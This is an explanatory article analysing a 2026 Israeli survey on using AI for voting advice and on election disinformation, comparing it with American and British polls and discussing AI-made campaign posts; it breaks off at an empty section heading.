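# The August 2026 Israel Internet Association Survey on AI Voting Advice and Election Disinformation

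## The survey, its sponsor and the election

The Israel Internet Association published a survey on 30 August 2026 in which 25% of respondents said they were considering or intended to use artificial intelligence (AI) or another online service to help decide their vote in the coming general election. About 71% said they had frequently or occasionally come across false information about the election, and 48.2% said the same about people using AI to harm or defame someone.

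The Israel Internet Association paid for the survey, and the Geocartography Group, a research firm, polled 1,005 respondents. The figures came out about eight weeks before the 27 October election. Ynetnews and JNS both put the AI finding in their headlines, *One in four Israelis may use AI to decide vote in election* and *Quarter of Israelis may use AI to decide how to vote*.

### The sponsor

The association is a non-profit whose oldest work is technical. It dates from 1994, according to its entry with the ccNSO, the organisation of country-code registries within ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names worldwide. Two of its staff, Ring and Yasur, describe its current work in *Introduction to Disinformation and Fake News*. It manages the registries for addresses ending in .il and the Hebrew equivalent, and runs the exchange through which Israel's internet providers pass traffic to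 one another. It also runs a helpline for people in trouble online, teaches digital literacy, and does research and policy work on the internet in Hebrew.

In December 2023 the association gave the Israeli parliament's science and technology committee a brief on the use of AI in wartime disinformation campaigns. According to the Internet Society's *Weaponizing AI for Disinformation*, parliamentary researchers cited the brief at length in their own papers for the session, along with the association's earlier proposals for regulating social networks. On 12 October 2026, two weeks before the vote, Maariv's *The Elections Are Approaching and the Fakes Are on the Way* reported that the association had urged Google, Meta, TikTok, OpenAI and other companies to act against fake news and foreign interference.

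The sponsor had a cause that high figures help. This is normal for commissioned surveys, and an outside firm did the polling. It is still a reason to want the exact questions, because small changes in wording can shift answers about "fake news" or "considering AI" by more than the margin of error.

### The election

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has 120 seats, and the whole country forms a single constituency. Each party or alliance of parties puts up a list of candidates in a fixed order, and each voter puts the slip of one list into an envelope. Lists that win at least 3.25% of the valid ballots share the seats in proportion to their votes. In 2026 this threshold came to 184,947 votes. Since 3.25% of 120 is 3.9, a list that just passes the threshold gets about four seats, while one that just misses it gets none.

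Voters do not elect the prime minister directly. After the election, the president picks a politician to try to form a government, and that politician must assemble a majority of at least 61 seats from the lists elected to the Knesset.

The main contenders in 2026 were Likud, the party of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu; Yashar, led by the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot; and Together, which Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid jointly formed in April. In *Israel's 2026 elections*, Paz and van Veen (2026) tracked what ten leading figures said in public between April and June. Of 188 statements, 55 concerned the drafting of ultra-Orthodox men into the army, 43 the occupation and annexation of Palestinian territory, 36 the war with Hezbollah, and 35 the war with Iran. The cost of living and judicial reform had become less prominent topics.

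Eleven lists won seats, and turnout was 77.9%. The table gives the final count, which Israel National News reported on 30 October in *Final election results released* (2026).

| Bloc | Lists and seats | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing coalition | Likud 27, Otzma Yehudit 7, United Torah Judaism 7, Shas 6, Religious Zionist Party 6 | 53 |
| Opposition | Yashar 21, Together 12, The Democrats 8, Yisrael Beytenu 7 | 48 |
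| Arab parties | Joint List 11, Ra'am 8 | 19 |

Likud came first, but neither large bloc reached 61 seats without the Arab parties, which won a record 19, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026). On 7 November, President Isaac Herzog gave Eisenkot the first chance to form a government, Scheer reported in *Netanyahu rival Eisenkot seeks 'wide' government but path to power uncertain* (2026). A month later, Eisenkot still had no deal and was considering asking for more time, according to Israel National News' *Eisenkot weighs mandate extension as haredi talks remain unresolved* (2026).

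### Why voters look for help, and two kinds of tool

Even counting only the eleven lists that won seats, a voter had 55 pairs to compare, against one in a two-candidate race. Most people narrow the field at once by ruling out a bloc or two, but the remaining choice is harder because lists within a bloc often agree on the campaign's dominant issue. Paz and van Veen found that Lapid, Bennett and Yair Golan of The Democrats were all on the same side on drafting the ultra-Orthodox. Anyone who leaned towards the opposition and cared mainly about the draft still had to choose between Together and The Democrats on some other ground.

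Past records were also a weak guide, because Together was a few months old and Yashar had no seats in the outgoing Knesset. Yashar overtook Together in the polls as Likud's main challenger only in late June. The electoral system also raises the questions of whether a list will pass the threshold and which parties it will form a coalition with, which have little to do with policy. The second question was still open more than a month after the election.

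One established aid is the voting advice application, an online questionnaire that matches a user's positions to those of the parties by a fixed rule. The makers choose statements and record each party's position on them. The user agrees or disagrees with each statement, and the program counts the matches.

In a made-up example of the scoring, the three statements are that ultra-Orthodox men should serve in the army, that Israel should annex the West Bank, and that prime ministers should serve at most two terms. A voter agrees with the first, disagrees with the second and agrees with the third. List A agrees with all three, so it scores 2 out of 3, or 67%. List B shares the voter's view on the draft and annexation but has no position on term limits, which earns half a point, so it scores 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. If the voter marks term limits as doubly important, List A gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 points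 out of 4 and List B gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 out of 4, so both score 75%.

The advice changed because the weighting changed, and anyone with the table of positions can check the calculation. The same answers always give the same ranking. Bias can still enter through the choice of statements or the way the makers record a vague party platform, but a critic can find it there. Because the format is fixed, the user cannot raise an issue that the makers left out or ask what a party did when it last held office.

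A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, by contrast, uses a large language model, an AI system that has learned from a huge body of text to produce likely continuations. It composes an answer piece by piece from the user's question, the earlier conversation and, often, web pages it has just retrieved. This process does not require a fixed table of party positions or a fixed scoring rule. Two people with the same opinions may get different suggestions because they phrased the question differently, and one person may get different suggestions on different days.

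A chatbot will take a wider range of questions than a voting advice application. Shaked Davran Zivan coordinates the association's work on digital literacy and online safety. Her opinion article for the news site Ynet, *Voting in Elections Is Not a Recipe Search, an Email Draft or Homework Help* (Davran Zivan, 2026), gives examples of what she expected Israelis to ask: which party best fits their positions, which candidate really advanced an issue they care about, and simply whom to vote for. A voting advice application can handle the first question. The second requires a record of what politicians did, and a chatbot will at least attempt to answer it.

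She worries that an answer can look balanced while it depends on the training material and the wording of the question. She adds that a chatbot adapts to its user over time, so a political conversation may reinforce what the user already assumed. The makers of a questionnaire control its table of positions, but outsiders can try to tamper with a chatbot's inputs by publishing material they hope it will pick up. Davran Zivan argues that the incentive to do this grows as more voters consult chatbots.

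The survey's 25% figure may include respondents who had only a matching questionnaire in mind, because the answer covered AI "or another online service".

### The sample and its margin of error

Press reports describe the sample differently. The Jerusalem Post, in the fullest English account of the release, described a broad, representative sample of 1,005 Israeli men and women, and CTech's *AI Enters the Israeli Election* also described a representative sample of Israelis. JNS reported that the respondents were internet users aged 18 and over, in a sample representative of Israel's Jewish and Arab population. If JNS is right, the reported "quarter of Israelis" is a quarter of adult Israelis who use the internet.

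JNS also gave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at a 95% confidence level. The margin is the range within which chance in drawing a sample would usually keep the result. If a pollster drew a great many samples of the same size in the same way, about 95 in 100 of them would land within that distance of the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

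where p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95%. For the AI finding this gives 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,005), or about 2.7 points. The 25% therefore stands for something between roughly 22% and 28%. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, at 3.1 points for a sample this size, and this is evidently the source of the rounded figure of 3. For the 71% who reported false information the margin is 2.8 points. For the 48.2% who reported harmful uses of AI it is 3.1, so the survey cannot settle whether that group is a little under or a little over half of the population it sampled.

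Margins of error are larger for smaller groups within the sample. The association reported that 73.3% of right-wing respondents and 68.9% of left-wing ones had encountered false information, a gap of 4.4 points. The press reports give no group sizes, but even if the whole sample had been split evenly between right and left, with nobody in the centre, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.6 points. The real groups were smaller, so the real margin was wider. Chance alone could have produced the gap, so the survey is best read as finding no clear difference between the camps.

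### What the margin leaves out

This arithmetic assumes that every member of the population had a known chance of being sampled. The formula does not account for people whom the pollster could not reach or who refused to answer.

The most obvious gap is people who are offline, because the survey sampled only internet users. Offline people are not spread evenly across the country. Ring and Yasur name the groups for which the association tries to narrow the digital divide: Arab society, ultra-Orthodox society and older people. These groups matter politically. The two ultra-Orthodox parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, won 13 seats between them and the Arab parties won 19, together more than a quarter of the Knesset.

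The AI figure, at least, is probably too high, because people who don't use the internet are unlikely to plan to consult a chatbot. The size of the error is harder to estimate. If, for illustration, one adult in ten were offline and none of them would use AI for this purpose, the figure would fall from 25% of internet users to 22.5% of all adults. That 2.5-point difference is about as large as the published margin of error, and surveying more internet users would not remove it.

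The Israel Democracy Institute's *Surveys, Pollsters and What Lies Between* (2026) summarises a June 2026 conference where Israeli pollsters discussed how their methods had changed. They had moved from door-to-door interviews to landlines, mobile phones and internet panels, and then to experiments with AI and synthetic respondents. They still regarded face-to-face interviews as the most accurate way to cover the population, including groups such as the Bedouin of the Negev desert. But these interviews are slow and expensive, and the share of people willing to open the door has fallen from over 90% to around 50% or less.

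The word "representative" also needs a definition, because an Israeli pollster can call a sample representative after leaving out an entire community. In March 2025 the research company Ipsos surveyed 511 Israeli adults through its internet panel to evaluate a government campaign against foreign influence online. Ipsos' *Campaign Effectiveness* (2025) describes the sample as random and representative "of the relevant population", then adds in brackets that this excludes the ultra-Orthodox. Nothing suggests that Geocartography made the same exclusion.

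Pollsters try to correct uneven coverage by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. For its *Israeli Voice Index June 2026* (2026), the Israel Democracy Institute interviewed 603 Jews and 151 Arabs between 28 June and 1 July, so Arabs made up 20% of the respondents. On the country's security, 22.1% of the Jews and 55.7% of the Arabs were very pessimistic. The published total is 27.8%, which means Arab answers were weighted to about 17% of the sample. Weighting corrects the balance between groups, but it doesn't show whether the ultra-Orthodox people who answer online questionnaires resemble those who never see one, and I would be surprised if they did.

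The same table also shows how much Jewish and Arab answers can differ behind a single national figure. The press reports of the association's survey do not break down the 25% by Jewish and Arab respondents.

The reports in JNS, The Jerusalem Post, Ynetnews and CTech do not give the full questionnaire or the dates of the fieldwork, and they do not say how Geocartography reached its respondents.

The interview method most directly affects the answers to the AI question. If the firm used an internet panel, its respondents had signed up to answer questionnaires online and were probably more at ease with chatbots than the average internet user. If interviewers telephoned, some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to a stranger that they would ask an AI about their vote. The dates matter more for the findings on false information, since exposure tends to build up during a campaign, and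 someone interviewed in July would have seen less of this one than someone interviewed in late August.

Israeli law does require pollsters to disclose some of this to the authorities. *To Prevent Manipulation* (Ettinger, 2026) reports that in late July the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, reminded polling firms and the media that they had to send it the questions and results of every poll they presented to the public. The committee wanted to check for attempts to mislead voters. But it was concerned with polls that project seats, and the rule may not cover a survey of online habits.

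## What the "one in four" figure measures, and how many voters ask chatbots

The survey's 25% combines people who were considering using AI or another online service with people who intended to use one. JNS, which gave the fullest English wording, reported only the combined figure. The 25% could therefore be mostly people who had decided to ask a chatbot, or mostly people who had not ruled out looking at some website.

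The Jerusalem Post's *Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows* described people as considering AI, as did *One in Four Israelis Is Considering Getting Help from AI to Decide Whom to Vote For* (2026), from the Hebrew news site Walla. Ynet's Hebrew headline, *A Quarter of Israelis Will Ask the AI Whom to Vote For*, made this a prediction, but the article's first sentence used "considering" (Wullman, 2026). With less room, none of the three headlines mentioned the other online services.

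Eight weeks later, on election day, Kennedy (2026) reported the figure to a British audience in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* for Channel 4 News. She kept the words "considering or intending" but applied them to AI chatbots and to a quarter of all Israelis, and she called the statistic alarming. According to JNS, the sample consisted of internet users, and the tool did not have to be a chatbot.

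For Ynet's headline to be right, everyone who was considering the idea would have to act on it, the tool would have to be an AI, and they would have to ask it which list to vote for. Each condition excludes some people, and surveys from elsewhere give a rough idea of how many.

### From considering to doing

In April 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,082 American adult citizens whether they had ever used AI for various tasks. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports people who had done so separately from people who had not but would consider it. Voting was not among the 23 tasks listed, but the results still show how much a figure grows when it includes people who would consider using AI as well as those who have used it.

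For product recommendations, 30% had used AI and another 29% would consider it. For advice on a personal matter, the shares were 25% and 19%, and for entertainment recommendations, 19% and 37%. In a separate question on therapy, 6% had used AI and 17% would consider it. Across the 23 tasks, the share who had used AI or would consider it was, at the median, twice the share who had used it. It was 1.2 times the share of users for looking up the answer to a question, which most people had already tried, and 3.5 times for creating or editing audio, which few had.

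Dividing the Israeli 25% by 2 gives 12.5%, and dividing it by 3.5 gives about 7%. The larger divisor may be more accurate, because asking AI about a vote is fairly rare. The conversion is crude, though. Someone who "would consider" asking may never have thought about it before the pollster raised it, while someone who is "considering" it has at least a particular election in mind, which is a reason to discount the Israeli figure less.

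Actual use could also match or exceed intention, because some Israelis who had no such plan in August will have opened ChatGPT in October when the choice was hard or a friend suggested it. If half of the 25% followed through and 5% of everyone else asked a chatbot on impulse, the total would be 12.5% plus 3.75%, or about 16%. For use to reach 25% with the same follow-through, one in six of the people who were not considering it in August would have had to start within eight weeks, which is possible but would be a fast change.

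A scale of likelihood would have been clearer than one broad category. In May 2026 the pollster Change Research asked 1,892 American registered voters how likely they were to use various sources to learn about candidates. CaucusAI (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reported that 15% were very or somewhat likely to use an AI chatbot and 58% were very unlikely to. That leaves 27% in between. People who think they are somewhat unlikely to do something can still truthfully say they are considering it, so the same electorate could produce a "considering" figure anywhere from 15% to 42%.

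Only 9% of respondents who were undecided between the parties in the congressional race were likely to use a chatbot, even though they had the most obvious use for help. They were also less likely than committed voters to use the other sources on the list.

### What counts as another online service

Some respondents may have understood "online service" broadly, so the 25% could include people who planned only to search Google or read party websites, in addition to those who had a matching questionnaire in mind.

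Few people probably took it that broadly. In the Change Research poll, 62% of American voters were likely to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and 57% were likely to use candidates' own websites. If Israelis browse similarly and had counted it, the result should have been well above 25%. Most of those who said yes probably meant something that gives advice, either a chatbot or a matching questionnaire. How the 25% divides between those two is unknown, and anyone who meant a questionnaire doesn't count toward the headline figure.

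Google also places AI-written summaries above many of its search results, so a voter can read an AI's account of a party without choosing to use a chatbot. CaucusAI could not determine what share of political searches produce one. A voter who gets help from AI only through these summaries would probably say no if asked about using AI to decide, so surveys that count deliberate chatbot use underestimate how many voters read AI-written election information.

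### Help with a decision and a recommendation

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent a long evening going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list every race, told it that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and went through the Senate candidates' positions on issues such as immigration. ChatGPT said it should not tell him how to vote but could examine the candidates against criteria he chose.

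Johnson would clearly have counted as a "yes" in the Israeli survey, even though the chatbot declined to recommend anyone. Other voters who spoke to NPR used chatbots to make tables comparing candidates for governor, research minor races that get little news coverage, or check viral claims. All of these uses help voters decide, and many resemble what a voter might once have done with a newspaper's election guide.

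Americans seem to distinguish between AI that helps them choose a candidate and AI that recommends how to vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, 37% said they would be very or somewhat comfortable using an AI chatbot to help them decide which candidate to vote for in the midterms, and 38% said they would not be comfortable at all. A month later, 8% of YouGov's respondents thought publicly available AI tools should be allowed to recommend how people should vote, while 73% thought they should not.

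One question concerns a person's own comfort and the other a rule for everybody, so the answers aren't directly comparable. Someone might trust themselves with a chatbot's recommendation but not their neighbours. Still, the 29-point gap suggests that many people who would accept help would object to being told whom to choose.

### Surveys of use in the United States and Britain

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, two to three weeks before the midterms. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% were using chatbots to find information about the elections. About half of US adults use chatbots for something, so most chatbot users were not using them for election information.

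*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, breaks down what the 8% wanted. Of these 427 respondents, who could name several purposes, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 65% had looked for information about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share had wanted practical information about registration, polling places or postal voting.

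Forty per cent of 8% is 3.2%, or about one American adult in 31. The margin of error on the 40% is 5.7 points, because so few people answered that question. This puts the share of all adults between about 2.7% and 3.7%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 8%. Some of these people may have wanted a method for choosing, such as which issues to compare, rather than a candidate's name. On the other hand, voters who decided in the last fortnight had not yet had a chance to ask.

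McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, ten days after Pew had written of "few Americans". Both descriptions are correct, because 8% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States is more than 20 million people.

The closest American match to the Israeli question comes from the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported how many had used or planned to use AI for each of four purposes:

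- to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 21%
- to find out how to vote, 12%
- to find out how to register, 10%
- to decide whom to vote for, 10%

The last item, like the Israeli one, concerns AI and the voting decision itself, but it leaves out other online services and people who were only considering the idea. The result was 10%, against 25% in Israel. Labow introduced all four results, including the 21%, by remarking that few adults were using AI as a source for the election, whereas Kennedy found the 25% alarming.

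For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the July 2024 general election. According to AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 32% of chatbot users had used one to look for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

The figure of 13% of British voters reflects the chatbots and habits of 2024. Oddly, it is higher than the 8% of American adults Pew found two years later, when chatbots were more common. If 32% of users equals 13% of voters, then about 41% of British voters were using chatbots in 2024. Pew found that about half of American adults used chatbots, but only 15% of those users sought election information. British users would have been about twice as likely to do so as American users were two years later.

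The gap is more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from a real national difference of that size, though such a difference is possible. Information "directly relevant" to a voter's choice covers a great deal, including hospital waiting lists and immigration figures. An American who asked about those might not describe it as looking for information about the 2026 elections.

### How far wording could explain the spread

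The table orders the results by how much each question required of the respondent, starting with willingness to use AI and ending with asking for advice.

| What the question counted | Survey and respondents | Purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being comfortable with it | Verasight, March 2026, 1,000 US adults | A chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for | 37% |
| Considering or intending | Israel Internet Association, August 2026, 1,005 Israeli internet users | AI or another online service to help decide a vote | 25% |
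| Being very or somewhat likely | CaucusAI, May 2026, 1,892 US registered voters | A chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Having used or planning to use | Labow's AP-NORC poll, September 2026, 2,140 US adults | AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Having used or planning to use | Labow's AP-NORC poll, September 2026, 2,140 US adults | AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% |
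| Having used | AISI, around July 2024, 2,499 UK adults | A chatbot for information relevant to an electoral choice | 13% of eligible voters |
| Using now | Van Green's Pew survey, October 2026, 5,273 US adults | A chatbot for any election information | 8% |
| Having asked for suggestions | Van Green's Pew survey, October 2026, 5,273 US adults | A chatbot for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | About 3% |

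Within one country and one year, the share ranges from 3% to 37% depending on the question. The Israeli 25% falls within that range, so wording alone could explain the whole gap between it and Pew's 8% for Americans.

Comparing Pew with AP-NORC gives the cleanest test of wording, because both use randomly recruited panels and their surveys covered all US adults within a month of each other. Of Pew's 8%, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, which is about 6% of adults. In AP-NORC's survey, 21% had used a chatbot to learn about a candidate or issue. For choosing a candidate, the figures are about 3% for Pew and 10% for AP-NORC. AP-NORC's result is 3 to 3.5 times Pew's in both cases.

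Two differences in wording probably explain most of the gap between the AP-NORC and Pew figures. AP-NORC counted people who planned to use AI as well as those who had used it, and it asked about "AI", which can include the summaries in search results, while Pew asked about chatbots. If the same ratio held in Israel, the 25% who were considering or intending to use AI would correspond to about 8% who asked for suggestions on how to vote. The true number could be even lower, because people can consider using AI without planning to.

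Asking about "politics" instead of "elections" changes the result even more. In Verasight's survey, 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The remaining 44% sometimes do, which is more than five times the share that Pew found using them for the elections.

Some of the spread has other causes. Change Research recruited its respondents through digital advertisements and text messages, and polled them six months before the vote, when few people were thinking about candidates. It also listed chatbots alongside news articles, friends and family, social media and Google, which may have made chatbots look less appealing than they would in a separate question.

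### What could be different about Israel

Chatbot use is more common in Israel than in the United States. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* describes a 2026 study in which 88% of the Israeli public used ChatGPT and 82% used Instagram. Pew's figures imply that 15% of American chatbot users turn to chatbots for election information. If Israeli users did so at the same rate, they would make up 13% of the population, compared with the 8% Pew found in the United States.

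The same calculation works for AP-NORC's question. Ten per cent of all American adults had used or planned to use AI to decide their vote, and about half of American adults use chatbots, so the share among users is roughly 20%. Twenty per cent of 88% is about 18%. That is about seven points short of 25%, but it leaves out Israelis who were only considering the idea or who had a questionnaire in mind.

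Such estimates are probably too high. When nearly everybody uses ChatGPT, many users open it only occasionally, for example to translate a message, and they are less likely than enthusiasts to discuss an election with it.

Israelis may also have more reason to look for help. In the Israel Democracy Institute's (IDI) 2025 survey for its annual democracy index, only 26% felt that any party closely represented their views, the lowest share since 2003. IDI's *Special Review of Public Opinion Ahead of 2026 Elections* adds that 35% felt partly represented and 34% not at all. When the institute asked what would most influence their choice of party, 58% of Jewish respondents named its platform on security, religion or the economy, and 17% named its leader. A tool that compares platforms would suit voters who choose by platform but feel close to no party.

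It is not clear that Israel's many party lists create more demand for help than American ballots, which can each hold a dozen or more races, many with candidates voters have never heard of. In the same survey, 40 per cent agreed that it makes no difference whom you vote for. Agreement was much higher among younger people, who in most countries are the heaviest users of chatbots. Voters who think the choice is pointless have little reason to research it.

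Differences in turnout also widen the gap between the American and Israeli figures. Pew and AP-NORC surveyed adults in general, including the large share of Americans who do not vote in midterm elections and so have no voting decision for AI to help with. Turnout in Israel was 77.9%.

These rough conversions, which use ratios from American surveys, suggest that between 7% and 18% of Israeli internet users actually used AI to help decide their vote, and that fewer asked it outright which list to choose. Only a poll with the same question in both countries could show how much of the difference between them is real.

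### Age groups, and a figure from after the vote

JNS did not break down the 25% by age. In the American surveys, younger people are consistently more open to using chatbots for help with elections. According to the FingerLakes1.com report, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. CaucusAI found that 21% of voters under 35 were likely to use one, compared with 8% of those over 65. In Verasight's survey, 48% of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over.

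Age may make less difference in Israel. In the study that CTech described, 90% of people aged 18 to 34 used ChatGPT, compared with 88% of the whole public. Differences between communities could matter as much as age. CaucusAI found that 21% of American voters of colour were likely to consult a chatbot about candidates, compared with 12% of white voters. Separate figures for Jewish and Arab Israelis would show whether there is a similar gap in Israel.

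The Israeli telecommunications company Bezeq published a post-election figure in its annual internet report on 30 November 2026. Wullman's *Not Just a Work Tool* (2026), a Ynet article, reported that AI chatbots had reached 96% of Israeli households. One in three Israelis accepted an AI's recommendations even when they doubted them, and 13% said they had changed their vote because of content made with AI.

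The 13% does not count people who asked a chatbot how to vote, because content made with AI could mean a party's campaign video or a deepfake in someone's feed as well as a chatbot's answer. The figure could therefore include people who have never opened ChatGPT. It would also leave out anyone who consulted ChatGPT for hours but stuck with their usual party.

The number is also very large if taken literally, since 13 per cent of the vote is worth nearly 16 of the Knesset's 120 seats, although switches in opposite directions would partly cancel out. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and a voter who moved from Likud to Yashar during weeks full of AI-made clips might credit the clips with a decision already made because of the war or the draft. The Bezeq figure is therefore better evidence that Israelis felt influenced by AI than that they were. The number of Israelis who asked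 a chatbot about their vote lies somewhere between the share who were open to doing so in the August survey and the share who told Bezeq that AI had swayed them.

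## False information, fake accounts and AI-made smears: what people reported and what was documented

The Israel Internet Association also asked respondents what they had seen online and what they feared from the rest of the campaign. The Jerusalem Post and CTech reported the same results on what respondents had seen. The last column of the table shows the percentage not covered by the published answers, including people who gave no answer.

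| What respondents had come across | Frequently or occasionally | Other published answer | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information about the election | About 71% | Never: about 15% | About 14% |
| Fake or impersonating accounts | 56.8% | Never: about 20% | About 23% |
| AI used to harm or defame another person | 48.2% | Rarely: 25.6% | About 26% |

In addition, 69% were very or extremely concerned that political discourse around the election would lead to more violence online.

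The press reports give only a combined figure for "frequently" and "occasionally", so the 71% could be mostly people who saw false claims every day or mostly people who remembered a few dubious posts. The AI result depends heavily on which answers are counted, since including people who had rarely seen such uses raises it from 48.2% to 73.8%.

### Two questions that were wider than the election

In press reports of the survey, only the question about false information mentioned the election. The AI question was about harm to "another person", who could be a politician, a singer or a classmate. An account posing as a bank or a delivery company would also count as an impersonating account. The survey was reported under election headlines, and Wullman's added that fakes were already flooding the internet, so readers could easily mistake all three results for campaign figures.

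The association drew a broader conclusion, which fits the wording better. It said that impersonation, disinformation and harmful uses of AI were already part of ordinary life online, and that the campaign could make them worse. To show that the campaign did so, the association would need answers to the same questions from a quieter period.

The association ran an earlier survey on news consumption and exposure to disinformation with the Technion, Israel's institute of technology, between September and December 2024. *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), a report by the State Comptroller, who audits the Israeli government, cites the survey's finding that 58% of Israelis often got their news from social networks. That makes widespread contact with false claims plausible, but it measures where people get news, so it can't serve as a baseline for the 71%.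 Israel was also at war in late 2024, so even if both surveys had asked an identical question, the comparison would have been between wartime and an election campaign.

### What people can report about being deceived

Respondents who believed a fabricated story would not have reported it as false, which lowers the survey figure. Others will have counted true but hostile stories about their own party as fake, which raises it. The survey can't measure the size of either error.

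A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let e be the share of people who really met false election information, h the share of those who recognised it, and f the share of everyone else who wrongly believed they had met some. The survey result is then

e × h + (1 − e) × f

The same headline figure could come from a country where nearly everyone meets false information or one where half do, as two invented examples show. If 90% of people met false information, three quarters of them recognised it, and 35% of those who met none wrongly thought they had, the share reporting it would be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 71%. If only half met any, 90% of them recognised it, and 52% of the rest wrongly thought they had met some, the share would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.52, which is also 71%.

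Better fakes could lower the share of Israelis who report seeing false information. According to Cohen's *Elections in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gal Yavetz of Bar-Ilan University thought in July that most of the public was already immune to AI-made messages, but that within two years people would struggle to tell real from fake. If he is right, people will recognize less of the false information they see, and a repeat of the survey in 2028 could find fewer Israelis reporting it even as more of it reached them.

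Press coverage has the opposite effect. Someone who reads that the elections committee ordered a party to delete a fake video has in a sense come across the fake and may well say so to a pollster, despite never having been deceived by it.

The comptroller describes foreign influence as covert work by operators who pose as locals so that the audience does not know whom it is listening to. The 56.8% therefore counts people who spotted a fake account or thought they did, and accounts that went undetected would not add to it.

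### Right, centre and left

On the right, 73.3% of respondents reported false election information, compared with 69.5% in the centre and 68.9% on the left. The difference could mean that right-wing voters see more falsehoods or that they distrust the media more.

Both readings ask too much of the sample, and more so if the camps differed in size. Assume, for example, 500 respondents on the right, 250 in the centre and 150 on the left, which leaves about 100 who chose none of them. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is

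1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where each p is a group's share and each n its size. For right and left this gives 8.4 points, nearly twice the 4.4-point gap. The true difference could be anything from 13 points more exposure on the right to 4 points more on the left. For right and centre the margin is 6.9 points, against a gap of 3.8. With the same balance between the camps, the pollster would have needed about 2,350 right-wing and left-wing respondents, instead of 650, to bring the margin down to 4.4.

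The association interpreted the results as showing that voters across the political spectrum encounter false information. That is fair as a description of how often people think they encounter it, but the camps may have had quite different falsehoods in mind. A voter who disbelieves a rumour that officials are spoiling right-wing ballot slips would count the rumour as false information, while a voter who believes it might count the official denial. Both would give the same survey answer, "frequently".

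### AI in the parties' own posts

The best count of AI use in the campaign comes from a project at the Open University of Israel led by Anat Ben-David. The project monitored the accounts of parties and candidates and identified where they had used AI, as Weizberg (2026) described in *Liberman and Eisenkot Riding a Horse?* for the business newspaper Globes. By election day it had analysed more than 50,000 posts, and Kennedy reported that almost 15% contained AI-generated material. Likud had the highest share of any party, at just under a third, and Netanyahu's share was more than a quarter.

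The project tracked AI use in general, including cartoons and invented scenery, so Kennedy's term for this material, "deepfakes", is too strong if the word means a realistic forgery of a real person. One post on Netanyahu's feed showed Eisenkot carrying a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, the leader of the Arab party Ra'am. Another popular one showed Eisenkot as a character from the video game Grand Theft Auto, stealing votes from the right and delivering them to Arab politicians. Nobody could mistake either for a recording, although both would count as AI used to defame someone.

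Other posts mixed invented and real material. A video on Netanyahu's feed shows AI versions of Netanyahu and Donald Trump sitting and laughing together, then cuts to real footage of bombs falling on Iran.

At a rate of 15%, a voter who read ten random posts by the politicians would have had an 80% chance of seeing at least one with AI content. Almost anyone who followed the campaign online would have come across AI-made propaganda. This makes the survey's 48.2% figure plausible but does not confirm it, because much of the AI material attacked nobody and the count continued for two months after the survey came out.

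A week before the vote, Hess (2026) separately checked party leaders' posts for Ynet in *The Aim Is to Smear*. Netanyahu's posts were again most often classed as AI. Hess also found 278 posts attacking Netanyahu, 3.6 times as many as attacked the next most frequent target. More than half of the posts on X by Eisenkot, Avigdor Liberman of Yisrael Beytenu and Yair Golan were negative.

AI made campaigning cheap, which may be why its use spread. Likud and Yashar used it most in the last week of August, but small parties were already starting to use it, according to Einhorn's *No Budget for an Election Campaign?* (2026) in Globes. By late September, small parties were taking it up in large numbers, Einhorn reported in *The Answer to the Electoral Threshold* (2026).

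Evidence on whether AI content drew more engagement is mixed. Ifigenia Moutzi, a researcher of online disinformation, analysed Israeli election posts from the start of October for Kennedy and found that AI-generated ones got nearly three times as many likes as the rest. But after the vote, Einhorn's *The First AI Election Is Over* (2026) reported that the parties that posted the most AI content did not always get the most response. Both findings can be true. Netanyahu has a large following and used a lot of AI, so his posts could raise the average for AI content even if the technology added nothing.

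### The labelling rules

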